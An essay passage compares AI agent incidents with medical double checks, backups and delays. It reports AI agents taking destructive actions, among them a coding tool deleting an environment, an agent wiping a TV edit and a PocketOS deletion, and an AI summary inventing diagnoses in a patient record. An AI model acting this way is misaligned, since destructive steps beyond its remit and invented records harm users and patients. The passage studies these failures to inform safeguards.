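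The cause of an incident is sometimes disputed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* summarizes reports that Amazon's coding tool Kiro deleted and recreated part of a working environment in December 2025, interrupting a cost-tracking service in one region of China for about 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and denies that AI was the cause. Both explanations could be true, because the tool could have chosen a destructive step and had permissions that should never have allowed it. The Decoder reports that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems.

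To estimate how often a check prevents harm, researchers would need reports of many incidents and near misses, and a count of the agents' actions. In health care, some of these reports may come from ECRI, a patient safety organization. Providers can now report AI-related risks there, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). Voluntary reports will probably miss most errors, as they did in the trials of nurses' double checks, but they could show which failures recur.

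### What a restore can't undo

In all three deletions, someone recovered at least most of the data, but recovery isn't guaranteed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a production that reportedly lost months of work. A company can prepare for deletions by keeping separate backups and testing them. But once a nurse has given a patient a dose of potassium, doctors can't remove it and can only treat the effects.

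Restoring a database doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. While PocketOS's data was missing, some rental companies couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Similarly, a clerk can reinstate appointment A23 in seconds, but patient P001 may have already read the cancellation message and stayed at home.

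An error in a health record can spread in the same way. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?* describes a healthy man in London who was invited to a diabetic eye screening in 2025. An AI summary of his hospital visit for tonsillitis had recorded angina, type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs, all of them invented. According to the NHS, a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft but accidentally saved the original version. A read-back comparing the saved summary with the corrected one would have caught this. A nurse questioned the entry the day after the letter arrived, before anyone had treated him based on it.

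Delay is also less useful in medicine. Railway can hold every deletion for 48 hours because customers seldom need data to disappear immediately. A patient with dangerously low potassium can't wait that long for a correct order to be carried out, and staff may have only a few minutes to cancel a wrong one.
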